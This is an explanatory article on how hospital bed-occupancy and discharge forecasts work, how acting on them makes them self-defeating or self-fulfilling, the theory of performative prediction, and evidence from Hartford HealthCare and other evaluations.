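# What goes wrong when hospital capacity forecasts start steering admissions and discharges

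## What do hospital capacity forecasts predict, and which decisions do they feed?

A hospital capacity forecast is an estimate of how many beds patients will need, and how many will come free, over the coming hours, days or weeks. The central quantity is occupancy, or census, which is the number of patients in a hospital's beds at a given time, or that number as a share of the beds for which the hospital has staff. Occupancy depends on length of stay, the time from a patient's admission to discharge. Managers use forecasts of both when they decide which patients to admit, move or send home.

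Hospitals forecast capacity largely because beds fill and empty at different hours. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* that arrivals at emergency departments peak in the morning and early evening, while discharges from the wards come late in the day. Until beds free up, patients wait or go to a ward that does not suit their illness. When they wrote, most hospitals forecast emergency admissions with a rolling average for each day of the week. Newer systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past records, and some update every hour.

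### One patient's route to a bed and out of it

Suppose a 78-year-old woman arrives at an English emergency department with pneumonia. A doctor examines her, asks a specialist for an opinion and decides to admit her. Site managers, who run bed allocation across the hospital, then decide which bed she gets and when. If no ward bed is free, she stays in the emergency department, which staff call boarding. NHS England's *Clinical site team and on call management* (2018) describes a pilot that split the site manager's job in two. One manager worked with the emergency consultant and the nurse in charge to forecast the beds they would need. The other controlled moves across the whole hospital, including transfers out of intensive care and planned admissions.

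On the ward, clinicians decide when she can leave. The UK government's *hospital discharge service requirements action cards for staff* require a team to review every patient twice a day, with a consultant taking part at least once. The team agrees which patients no longer meet the "criteria to reside", the clinical grounds for occupying an acute hospital bed. A consultant can also write discharge criteria in advance, so that a nurse or junior doctor can discharge the patient without another consultant review. Under the government's *Matron or Ward Manager Hospital Discharge Action Cards Revised*, staff ask at each ward round "Why not home, why not today?" and, if not today, when. The answer becomes her expected discharge date.

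After she leaves, the ward has to declare the bed available before the next patient can move in. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Standard Operating Procedure For In Patient Bed Declaration* gives the ward 30 minutes to do this, unless the bed needs a deep clean, and allows another 30 minutes for the next patient's handover and transfer. If she leaves at three, the next patient should be in the bed by four.

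Staff coordinate these separate decisions at the bed meeting. University Hospitals Birmingham holds bed meetings at 09:00, 12:00 and 16:30, another at 22:00 led by the clinical site manager, and more when the hospital is under pressure. Their stated purpose is to keep patients moving out of the emergency department. Providence Health Care's *Bed Meetings*, guidance from a Canadian hospital group, sets the weekday meeting at 09:00. Unit managers and nurse leaders arrive knowing their unit's projected discharges, expected transfers and any obstacles delaying patients. The unit manager has until 14:00 to clear those obstacles or pass them to a program director. Clinicians keep the authority to admit and discharge, but managers strongly influence whose scan, prescription or transport staff chase first.

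Under University Hospitals Birmingham's *Standard Operating Procedure for Trust Capacity Escalation* (2015), staff work out the bed deficit by comparing current and predicted demand for the day with empty beds and potential discharges. Suppose 12 patients are waiting for beds at nine in the morning and planners expect 40 more, while the hospital has 8 empty beds and 35 likely discharges. Demand is 52 and supply is 43, so the hospital is 9 beds short. The 40 expected patients and the 35 discharges are forecasts. The deficit also depends on judgement, because the senior clinical site manager may decide whether to include beds opened without funding, which count as demand.

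### The arithmetic of occupancy

Every occupancy forecast rests on an accounting identity:

occupancy tomorrow = occupancy today + admissions − discharges

A hospital with 400 patients that admits 80 and discharges 72 will have 408 the next day, counting transfers in as admissions, and deaths and transfers out as discharges. Staff know today's figure, so a forecast for tomorrow only has to estimate admissions and discharges. A forecast for a week ahead has to repeat the calculation seven times, and errors in the daily estimates can accumulate.

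Over longer periods a result from queueing theory, Little's law, connects the same quantities:

average occupancy = average admissions per day × average length of stay in days

If a hospital admits 80 patients a day and they stay 5 days on average, each day's admissions need 400 bed-days in total, so in a steady state patients fill 400 beds. If the average stay falls to 4.75 days, the same 80 daily admissions fill 380 beds. The hospital could free those 20 beds by sending every patient home six hours earlier, or one in four home a full day earlier.

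The law holds even when stays vary widely between patients, provided that the admission rate and average stay are roughly stable over the period. It gives only average occupancy, and a hospital that averages 400 patients needs more than 400 beds for its busy days. Freed beds can also be refilled. With an average stay of 4.75 days, a hospital that keeps 400 beds full admits about 84 patients a day, so a manager looking only at occupancy would see no change.

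### Three kinds of model

Some models forecast totals for a whole hospital from past totals, without following individual patients. They may predict occupancy or a flow that changes it, such as discharges. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, modelled discharges from the general wards of two American hospitals, one with 505 beds and one with 56. Their inputs included the hour, the weekday, recent discharges, the number of active discharge orders and how long current patients had been in bed. Their best model for predicting the number of discharges in the next four hours accounted for 89% of the variation at the large hospital and 84% at the small one.

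Predictions were less accurate when made further ahead. At the large hospital, the average error in predicting the afternoon's discharges was 11% at noon and 16% at eight in the morning. At the small hospital, the errors were 24% and 35%, which is unsurprising because five or six patients leave in a typical four hours, so one delayed departure is a large share of the total. Discharge orders correlated strongly with the number of discharges, so some of the accuracy presumably comes from counting decisions that doctors had already made.

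A separate group of models forecasts admissions from the emergency department. The bed planners who worked with King and colleagues at a London teaching hospital wanted to know, four times a day, how many beds they would have to find in the next four and eight hours. They had little use for the probability that a particular patient would be admitted. The researchers' software gives each patient currently in the department a probability of admission, using one of 12 models depending on how long the patient has been there. Age and means of arrival matter early in a visit, test results matter more later, and requests for a specialist's opinion are informative throughout. The software then combines these probabilities into a distribution for the total number of admissions, allowing for the chance that some will fall outside the time window and adding an estimate for people who have yet to arrive.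 The planners receive the result by email.

This method's forecasts of admissions in the eight hours after 16:00 were off by 4.0 on average, compared with 6.5 for a six-week rolling average. With data from the Covid-19 pandemic, the gap narrowed to 4.2 against 4.9. A forecast like this depends on the department working roughly as it did when the developers collected their data.

Patient-level discharge models estimate when each current inpatient will leave, either as a predicted length of stay or as a probability of discharge within a set time, often 24 or 48 hours. *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* (Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel, 2024) covers 101 papers from 2002 to 2022 on the time, number or destination of discharges, about half of which used machine learning. Destination matters to bed planners because a patient who is medically ready to leave may still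 be waiting for post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing care after the hospital stay).

*Artificial Intelligence in Demand and Capacity Modelling of Healthcare Systems*, by Ribeiro, Fan and colleagues, collects length-of-stay studies whose reported performance ranges from little better than chance to 98% accuracy. These results can't be ranked against each other because the studies cover different patients and define short and long stays differently. One model for children was wrong by three and a half days on average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out when a planner adds up the forecasts for a ward, but the forecasts for individual children are still wrong. Earlier research also found that sums of patient-level forecasts can be biased, which is partly why Acosta-Perez and colleagues chose hospital-level models.

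### Reading the accuracy figures

Developers report several measures of performance, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a model estimates each of ten ward patients' probability of going home by tomorrow evening, and four of them do.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
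| Went home | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Pairing each patient who left with each who stayed gives 24 pairs here. The patient who left had the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or about 0.88. Random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The London admission models had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on how long patients had been in the department.

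Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and what happens. Among many patients given an 80% chance of leaving, about 80 in every 100 should leave. In the example, the ten probabilities add up to 4.0, and four patients went home. A high AUC is not enough for counting beds, because a model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong total. If every probability were halved, the ranking would not change and the AUC would still be 0.88, but the sum would be 2.0, and a planner would expect two beds instead of four. King and colleagues checked calibration separately and found it good except in the models for the few patients still in the department after eight hours.

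Once staff turn probabilities into a list of names, they can measure the list's precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed patients who leave, and recall is the share of leavers who were on the list. If the ward lists only patients above 75%, it names A and B, who both go home, so precision is 100%. Recall is only 50%, because two other patients also leave. If the ward lists everyone above 15%, it catches all four leavers along with two patients who stay, so recall is 100% and precision is 67%. Low precision means that planners promise beds that do not become available, while low recall leaves patients boarding in the emergency department when beds upstairs are about to come free. The right cut-off depends on which mistake does more harm, which staff cannot determine from the model.

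### What a forecast can set in motion

A hospital that expects to run short of beds can open more, if it can find the nurses, or release beds it was holding back. Staff often keep general beds empty for patients coming out of surgery or intensive care, as Acosta-Perez and colleagues describe, and this makes patients in the emergency department wait longer. A reliable forecast of evening discharges would let staff hold fewer beds.

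Other actions reduce the number of patients coming in. Managers can postpone planned surgery, ask for ambulances to go to another hospital, or transfer patients with simpler needs to a neighbouring one. Doctors can raise the threshold for admission, so that a borderline patient who would have got a bed on a quiet day goes home with a follow-up appointment.

The remaining option is to speed up discharges. Staff can bring forward tests, medicines and transport for patients who are close to leaving, or look for patients who could leave sooner than planned. Scottish Government guidance describes staff going back to a script of questions in times of pressure "to identify potential additional discharges".

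Forecasts of spare capacity also prompt decisions. Healthcare IT News' *British tech firm Faculty partners with NHS to forecast A&E admissions* lists deciding when to prioritise planned care among the intended uses of one such tool. The uses of a forecast depend on how far ahead it looks. Four hours' notice is enough to hold or release a bed, but staff rotas and operating lists need days or weeks. Most of these actions change admissions or discharges, and so change the occupancy that the forecast predicted.

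### Products in use in 2025 and 2026

England's national tool forecasts at the longer end of that range. NHS England, which runs the health service there, began developing its A&E Demand Forecasting Tool with the company Faculty in April 2021 and has owned and maintained it alone since April 2023, according to NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025). (A&E, or accident and emergency, is the British name for the emergency department.) Each day the tool forecasts emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead, by age group, for individual hospitals and for larger areas. It mainly uses past admissions, along with temperature and public holidays. Users can compare old forecasts with the admissions that followed. The tool now covers attendances as well.

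The assessment describes the forecasting tool as "a capacity planning tool only" that will not influence decisions about individual patients. But its expected users include bed managers and emergency consultants, who routinely make such decisions.

NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* says the tool is about twice as accurate as a baseline model, which it does not identify. Every NHS trust, the type of organisation that runs England's public hospitals, can have the tool, but in December 2025 the UK government reported in *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* that it had only 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, an average of three to four in each. The government also credited the tool with speeding up treatment, but gave no figure.

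In the United States, commercial vendors supply many of these forecasts, and the descriptions that follow are largely theirs. GE HealthCare, a maker of medical equipment and software, launched CareIntellect for Operations on 15 September 2026. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the product combines two models. One forecasts pressure on units and whole hospitals up to 72 hours ahead, covering occupancy, staffing, boarding and incoming requests for beds. The other estimates each patient's day of discharge and updates the estimate hourly as test results, notes and orders enter the record. The software also recommends actions to charge nurses and unit managers. Duke Health in North Carolina and The Queen's Health Systems in Hawaii were to be the first to implement it.

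GE HealthCare already sold software for command centres, rooms where staff use live data to manage beds across a whole hospital or hospital group. The company says its Command Center software reaches nearly 500 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *GEHC to collaborate with HI, NC health networks on hospital operations AI*.

Newer products focus on individual patients. Sentara, a Virginia health system, uses software from Regard to help monitor patients and determine discharge timelines, joining more than 150 hospitals that use the company's technology, according to Woods (2026), in *Sentara hospitals are using AI to help monitor patients, determine discharge timelines*. Ambience Healthcare, which began with software for clinical notes, added a function called Discharge Readiness in November 2026. The company says the function continuously searches for clinical, practical and social barriers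 to discharge so that staff can address them earlier in the stay, according to Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite*.

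## How does acting on a forecast change what it predicted?

A hospital acts on a forecast to change what happens next, so its actions partly determine the outcome it later records. Those actions can stop the forecast from coming true (a self-defeating forecast) or make it come true (a self-fulfilling forecast). Occupancy forecasts tend to be self-defeating, while forecasts of when a patient will leave tend to be self-fulfilling.

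### Why occupancy forecasts tend to defeat themselves

Suppose a hospital with 400 beds receives a forecast of 410 patients for midnight. In response, wards bring forward 15 discharges and surgeons postpone 10 admissions, so 385 patients are present at midnight. The forecast was 25 higher than the actual count, but it might have been exactly right if the hospital had done nothing.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that prompts drastic public health measures and then appears wrong, largely because of those measures. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, describe a similar problem in patient care. A model flags a patient who is about to deteriorate, staff intervene, the patient stays stable, and a later evaluation may count the alert as a false alarm.

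Correcting the apparent error causes the harm. If a developer lowers the forecast by 25 on similar days, managers see a forecast of 385 when 410 patients will need beds unless they act. They do nothing, and 10 patients have no bed.

The action also affects the following day. Suppose the hospital normally admits 80 patients and discharges 80, and that the 15 patients who left early were due to leave tomorrow. Tomorrow's discharges fall to 65. If the 10 postponed patients also come in tomorrow, admissions rise to 90 and occupancy is 385 + 90 − 65 = 410, so the crowded night has only been delayed by a day. A model that treats 385 as the occupancy of an ordinary quiet night will forecast 385 again, which is 25 too low. If surgeons rebook the 10 patients for the following week instead, occupancy tomorrow is 400.

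In *A virtual evaluation of options for managing risk of hospital congestion*, Hou, Qin and Thompson (2022) simulated this kind of response using two years of data from a 330-bed Australian hospital. At eight each morning, the simulated hospital calculated the probability that midnight occupancy would exceed the number of beds. In one scenario, if the probability was above 85%, it sent home eight patients with less urgent conditions who each had one day of their stay left. Average midnight occupancy fell only from 311.8 to 308.6, but the number of days with less than 3% of beds free fell from about 80 a year to 55.

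The average moved little because the hospital acted on only about 100 days a year, and each early discharge saved a single bed-day. The crowded days changed much more. A hospital that responds well to its forecasts therefore has many fewer crowded days in its records, and a later model would need those days to learn to recognise crowding.

Acting on a forecast of spare beds can instead make the forecast too low. If managers see 380 patients forecast for 400 beds and bring in patients for planned surgery, the hospital ends up fuller than predicted. In both cases, managers move occupancy towards the level they want, so the gap between forecast and actual occupancy reflects their response as well as the model's errors.

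### Why predicted discharge dates tend to fulfil themselves

If a model predicts that the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia will leave hospital on Thursday, the ward books transport for that day, the pharmacy prepares her medicines for the morning, and a care agency arranges its first visit for the afternoon. She may be well enough to leave on Wednesday, but nobody is ready to look after her at home, so she stays another night. Or she may still be breathless on Thursday, but cancelling would mean losing the care package and perhaps waiting days for another. Either way she is likely to leave on Thursday, and the prediction will be recorded as correct even though it helped determine when she left.

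Discharging a patient too early is probably easier to catch than keeping one too long. A clinician can refuse to discharge a patient who is plainly too ill, and a patient who goes home too soon may come back. An unnecessary extra night usually looks the same in the data as a necessary one.

Hospitals adopt these forecasts so that staff can prepare. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a model that estimated each patient's remaining stay every day, for use across a 48-hospital system. It gave case managers a day's notice to arrange post-acute care and insurers' authorisations. On past data, the model accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in remaining stay, depending on the patient group. Preparing early can reduce delays for patients. But when a patient leaves on the predicted day, it also makes it hard to tell whether they left because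 they had recovered by then or because staff had planned for that date.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, suggest ranking patients by their probability of discharge, so that staff can prepare those most likely to leave first. Suppose two patients are equally ready to go, but the model gives one a 60% chance of discharge and the other 55%. The pharmacist has time to prepare medicines for only one of them before the evening and chooses the patient with 60%, who goes home while the other stays. The model appears to have ranked them correctly because the staff followed its ranking. As Xie and colleagues point out, a low error may mean that a model has captured the underlying process, or that the people using it steered events towards the prediction.

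Acting on a forecast for an individual patient can make it wrong or help it come true. If a model predicts a 30-day stay, a social worker might start looking for a nursing home place in the first week and get the patient out in 20 days. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, gives the example of a patient whom a model marks as likely to return to hospital. The prediction triggers follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. Staff try to prevent the predicted outcome if they treat it as a warning, but try to meet it if they treat it as a plan, and they try harder once managers enforce the predicted stay as a target.

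### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of these effects. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary machine learning methods seek the model with the lowest average error on data assumed to come from a fixed distribution, D. In the new theory, the distribution depends on the model in use. D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ (theta).

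The natural measure of error is then the performative risk:

performative risk of θ = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use would produce. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that the stable model's use produced. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model, so its developers see no reason to change it.

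A numerical example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, shows the difference. Suppose half the patients on a ward have moved from a drip to tablets. Without a forecast, 70% of the tablet patients and 30% of the drip patients would go home the next day. Staff then start preparing patients with high predictions for discharge and delaying the rest. Each 10 percentage points that a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the share of those patients who leave by 2 points.

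| Model | Predicted for tablet patients | Tablet patients who leave | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The figures for drip patients are the mirror image of these, so the stable model predicts that 25% of them will leave, and 25% do. If developers start with a prediction of 70% and keep retraining, it moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. In the original notation, μ is the strength of the real pattern and ε is the strength of the feedback, both 0.2 here. The stable model's distance from 50% is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model's is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the two models are the same only when there is no feedback.

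The optimal model's predictions are too extreme. It predicts 83% when 77% leave, because more extreme predictions lead staff to sort patients more sharply, which makes patients easier to predict. The stable model is perfectly calibrated but has a higher error.

Neither definition depends on whether the patients should have left. Under the stable model, 5 more tablet patients in every 100 go home than would have without it, and 5 more drip patients in every 100 stay. The extra departures may be people who had only been waiting for a prescription, or people who needed another night. The model's error is the same either way, because it is measured only by comparing predictions with what happened. A stable model can therefore be bad for patients, and there is a proof that a model can harm them while keeping its accuracy.

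When forecasts are self-defeating, there may be no stable model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues construct an example that closely fits a hospital. In the hospital version, the model gives a single probability that the hospital will be overfull. If it is 50% or more, managers act and always prevent overfilling. If it is lower, they do nothing and the hospital always overfills. After a period of successful action, the data contain no overfull nights, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Managers then do nothing, the hospital overfills, and the next model predicts 100%. Retraining alternates between these two predictions indefinitely.

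The forecast with the lowest error in this case is exactly 50%. It triggers action every time, so the hospital never overfills, and its squared error is 0.25. A constant forecast of 100% prevents crowding just as well, but it looks useless when judged on accuracy because its squared error is 1, the worst possible score.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly on a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, β limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, and γ is the function's minimum curvature. Under related conditions, every stable model also lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the error changes with the data. Weaker feedback, meaning a smaller ε, reduces this maximum distance.

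Hospitals can easily fail this test. With an all-or-nothing trigger, like the 85% threshold in the Australian simulation, a tiny change in the forecast can switch the whole response on or off. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In practice, staff may come to trust a forecast or learn to ignore it, and yesterday's early discharges affect today's occupancy.

Xie and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should study the whole sequence of forecast, action and outcome. They want hospitals and other users to record the model version, the forecast, the rule for acting on it, the action taken, any human override and the result. With such a log, an analyst could see that the count of 385 patients came after 15 early discharges and 10 postponements. The analyst would still have to estimate how many patients there would have been without those actions.

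The original theory also lacks that comparison. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models with one another but not with the case in which no model is deployed. Their framework therefore can't define the effect of introducing a model, which a hospital wants to know when deciding whether to buy a system. The 2024 paper adds that a model predicting what would happen without deployment does not minimise performative risk. Managers in the 410-patient example need such a model because they want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but choosing models by their measured error would count against it.

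*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that actively shape the data and yet make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Roughly, this means no practical statistical test can tell the predictions from real outcomes. This is troubling for predicted discharge dates because a model could pass every accuracy check even if much of its success came from bookings that staff made in response to its predictions.

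### Crowding is already in the training data

The feedback loop begins before a hospital starts using any model, because a length-of-stay model learns from past discharges, which doctors made under pressure for beds. The date a patient left reflects both how ill she was and how many people were waiting for her bed.

Bed numbers in Ireland fell during the recession after 2008 because the government cut spending. *The impact of inpatient bed capacity on length of stay* (Walsh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) analyses 2.2 million emergency discharges from 2010 to 2015, comparing hospitals that lost and regained beds at different times. The average stay fell by 6.4% between 2010 and 2012, and the paper associates about 42% of that fall with the loss of beds. A model trained on those years would have treated the shorter stays as normal for the patients' conditions.

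Studies of single services also found that patients tend to leave sooner when units are busier. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* reports that a 10% increase in load shortened stays after heart and chest surgery by two days. *Patient outcomes vs. service workload* examined 12 specialised burn services for adults in England and Wales. In 11 of them, patients were less likely to leave on a given day when more beds were free, although the effect was statistically significant in only four. In the service with the largest effect, each extra free bed cut the daily rate of discharge by about 10%.

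*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, which used two years of data from 203 California hospitals, found that stays grew longer as occupancy rose, up to a tipping point. Beyond it, hospitals discharged patients early to relieve the congestion. Above 93% occupancy, stays lengthened again, apparently because staff could no longer make up for the workload by working faster. A model trained mostly at one level of occupancy could therefore predict stays poorly at another, even for patients with the same illness.

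Wei and colleagues' discharge model shows how much of this information a good model uses. Their records covered 48,039 planned and 143,275 emergency admissions between February 2017 and January 2020 at four teaching hospitals in Oxfordshire, England, with about 1,100 beds. At noon each day, the model estimated every adult inpatient's probability of leaving in the next 24 hours. The researchers trained separate versions for planned and emergency patients on the first two years of data and tested them on the third. Each version used the 200 most useful of 1,152 variables.

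The AUC was 0.87 for planned patients and 0.86 for emergency patients. When the model predicted that a patient would leave, it was right about 56% of the time for planned patients and 57% for emergency patients. It identified 67% of the planned patients who left and 62% of the emergency patients who left. Adding up the probabilities gave more accurate totals, with an average error of 3.7 patients a day out of 41 planned-admission discharges and 7.2 out of 146 emergency ones.

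Hospital capacity factors were the third most informative of 16 variable categories for both groups, behind antibiotics and other medicines. They included the number of patients on the ward and how long current inpatients had stayed, which the researchers interpret as signs of pressure on beds. The model could not use the percentage of beds occupied, because the data did not include the number of available beds. High importance shows only that a variable helps prediction, and a ward's numbers may partly reflect the kind of patients it treats. But together with the Irish and Californian findings, the ranking suggests that the model had learned something about when hospitals hurry.

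The definition of the outcome matters too. Wei and colleagues counted anyone who left a bed within 24 hours, including patients who died or moved to another hospital group. This is sensible for counting beds, but a high probability then means that similar patients on similar wards have tended to leave, not that this patient is ready to go home.

Suppose a hospital has usually kept pneumonia patients for five days, but for four when the wards were full. On a full day, a model that includes crowding will predict a four-day stay. If the charge nurse takes this as a judgement about the patient's recovery and books transport for day four, the hospital again discharges a patient early because the wards are full, but the decision now appears to have clinical support. The discharge also reduces the number of patients on the ward, which is one of the inputs to the next prediction. *When Predictions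 Shape Reality* calls this a feature feedback loop, because a decision based on the model changes a variable that the model uses. If the hospital later retrains the model, the four-day stay becomes part of the training data.

After the pandemic began, the Oxford model's error in predicting the number of emergency discharges rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in why people came to hospital, in hospital capacity and in the support available outside hospital. A hospital that changes its own capacity in response to forecasts may also make them less accurate, though the study did not test this.

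### Freed beds fill again

The figure of 385 patients holds only if nobody takes the beds that managers freed. In a busy hospital, other patients usually will. Suppose the hospital accepts 5 transfers that a neighbouring hospital had requested and calls in 10 people from its surgical waiting list. Midnight occupancy is then 400, so the forecast of 410 looks only 10 too high rather than 25.

This kind of refilling requires only a queue of patients. A more contested idea is that when beds are free, doctors admit patients they would otherwise have sent home. Health economists call this Roemer's law, often summarised as "a bed built is a bed filled". *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* found that areas with more available beds had higher rates of hospital use, after allowing for other influences. The study compared areas rather than individual patients, so it could not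 establish that the beds caused the admissions.

Earlier Swedish studies found that emergency patients were less likely to be admitted when the hospital was crowded, but *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department*, which covered almost all emergency patients at two Swedish hospitals, found no such link. It concludes that the effect is plausible but may not be universal. So a planner should expect waiting patients to fill freed beds, but can't assume that doctors will also lower the threshold for admission.

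Longer stays can also reduce the number of free beds. If the burn services are typical, patients who remain after a round of early discharges may stay longer because there is no pressure to free their beds. A forecaster who knows only that 15 patients left early would miss both effects and predict too many empty beds.

### When several units answer one forecast

The managers in the 410-patient example were short of 10 beds and freed 25. Either postponing the 10 admissions or bringing forward 10 of the 15 discharges would have been enough. Because wards and surgeons both responded to the same shortage, the hospital had 15 empty beds at midnight, while 10 patients had had their operations postponed and 15 had gone home early. The excess grows as more units respond. If ten wards each see a shortage of 10 beds and each sends two patients home early, they free 20 beds.

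Published waiting times can cause this kind of overshoot. Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov, in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, found evidence that patients consider announced waits when choosing an emergency department. This can spread patients more evenly and shorten waits. But in their numerical experiments, announcements based on past averages could make patients swing between hospitals and wait longer on average if patients cared enough about delay. They also report evidence suggesting that such swings occur in American hospital networks.

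Hong Kong's public hospitals announce a waiting time for each emergency department, based on the previous three hours and updated every 15 minutes. In *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, Park, Ouyang and colleagues analysed more than 1.3 million visits to 17 departments. According to the published version, only 3.1% of patients responded to the announcements, and those who did would travel an extra 4.8 kilometres to save an hour's wait. The researchers estimated that waits would fall by 4.6% if 15% of patients responded and the announcements covered only the last hour.

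In an earlier version of the study, Park and colleagues simulated the three departments on Hong Kong Island. With the three-hour window, waits improved as awareness rose from zero, but raising it beyond roughly 20% to 30% did more harm than good. The announced figure described a queue that might already have cleared. When many people avoided that department together, they crowded a previously quiet one, and the announcement took time to reflect the change. Shortening the window to one hour reduced these swings.

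*Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) notes that lags like this are common when people receive the information before they arrive, and includes emergency rooms among its examples. Bed forecasts also have lags. If a hospital calculates its shortage at nine and doesn't revise it until noon, every ward sees the same figure for three hours, including wards that start looking for discharges after others have already found enough.

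These studies concern patients choosing where to go, so applying them to wards and surgeons is an inference. Unlike the patients in Hong Kong, wards belong to one organisation and can divide up the work. Staff at a bed meeting can ask two wards for five discharges each and tell the others to carry on as normal. Software that sends recommendations to each charge nurse separately has to subtract the beds that other units have already agreed to free before recommending more discharges.

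## Have these systems shortened stays or freed beds?

Some hospitals report shorter stays since they began using discharge predictions, and some report less boarding since they opened a command centre. Most of these reports compare a hospital only with its own past, so other changes could explain the improvement. Two evaluations also used a comparison group. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital network in Connecticut, estimated that its prediction tool shortened the average stay by about two-thirds of a day. Researchers who studied the command centre at Bradford Royal Infirmary, in northern England, found no clear effect on patient flow.

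### Hartford's morning predictions

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool used at Hartford HealthCare, which runs seven acute hospitals with more than 2,400 inpatient beds. They range from community hospitals with about 150 beds to a teaching hospital licensed for 867. Hospital staff, academics and a data consultancy began developing the tool in 2020. Every morning it estimates each inpatient's chance of discharge in the next 24 and 48 hours, along with the risk of death, the likely destination after discharge and the chance of moving into or out of intensive care. The software extracts patients' records at midnight and the data take about eight hours to arrive, so the predictions don't reflect anything staff learn overnight.

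The developers trained a separate model for each hospital. The largest hospital's model had performed poorly at three others because they code departments and services differently. On records from after the training period, the AUC for predicting discharge within 48 hours ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. The predictions also depend on the day of the week and the number of patients a ward discharges each day, so, like the Oxford model's predictions, they reflect how a ward works as well as how ill its patients are.

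Doctors don't have time to weigh eight probabilities for every patient, so the tool shows a green alert beside anyone whose chance of leaving in the next 24 or 48 hours is above the threshold for that period. The network wanted about 70% of these alerts to be right, and the developers first set both thresholds at 50%. After three months, staff asked the developers to flag more possible discharges, even if more alerts were wrong, so the developers lowered the thresholds. The table gives the results at the largest hospital. Its last two rows apply these results to 1,000 patient-days on which the patient really was within 48 hours of leaving.

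| | Original alert | Revised alert |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for leaving within 24 hours | 50% | 25% |
| Threshold for leaving within 48 hours | 50% | 40% |
| Precision | 69.8% | 62.1% |
| Recall | 59.8% | 74.6% |
| Correct alerts | 598 | 746 |
| Wrong alerts | 259 | 455 |

The revised alert adds 148 correct alerts and 196 wrong ones, so only 43% of the extra alerts are right. A wrong alert may take just a minute to discuss, or it may lead staff to book transport for someone who isn't ready to leave. These figures come from past records, and the share of correct alerts may rise in use simply because staff act on the alerts and help make them come true.

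The team that reviews a patient each day also enters an expected discharge date. When Na and colleagues used those dates to rank patients by how soon they would leave, the AUC for discharge within 48 hours was 0.52 to 0.69, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for the models. They write in their abstract that combining the two kinds of prediction enables 10% to 28.7% more discharges, but this range measures how many more discharges staff could have prepared for. At the largest hospital, the doctors' dates identified 68% of the patients who left within 48 hours, and adding the patients flagged by the model's alert would have raised that to 88%. All of these patients left anyway, so the increase doesn't show that any extra patient went home.

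The paper's introduction also describes a gain in accuracy, but that gain comes from a different list, which includes only patients picked by both the doctors and the alert. At the largest hospital, 72% of the patients on that list left within 48 hours, compared with 50% of the patients the doctors picked. Neither this list nor the longer one gives a ward both improvements.

### The estimate of 0.67 days

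Hartford expanded the tool after a small pilot at its largest hospital. Among patients of four doctors who had access to it, the average stay fell from 5.84 days in the last quarter of 2020 to 5.49 a year later. The hospital did not adjust for other differences between the two periods, such as the level of Covid-19.

The later evaluation compared 15 units that had fully adopted the tool by January 2023 with 12 that had not. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. The table gives average stays in days for patients who left between 15 January and 15 April each year.

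| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units using the tool by 2023 | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 | +0.22 |
| 12 comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 | +0.89 |
| Difference | | | | −0.67 |

Stays in the units that used the tool were slightly longer in 2023 than in 2021. The tool appears to have saved 0.67 days only because stays in the comparison units grew by almost a whole day. That estimate is right if stays in both groups would have grown by the same amount without the tool, but too high if something that affected only the comparison units lengthened their stays.

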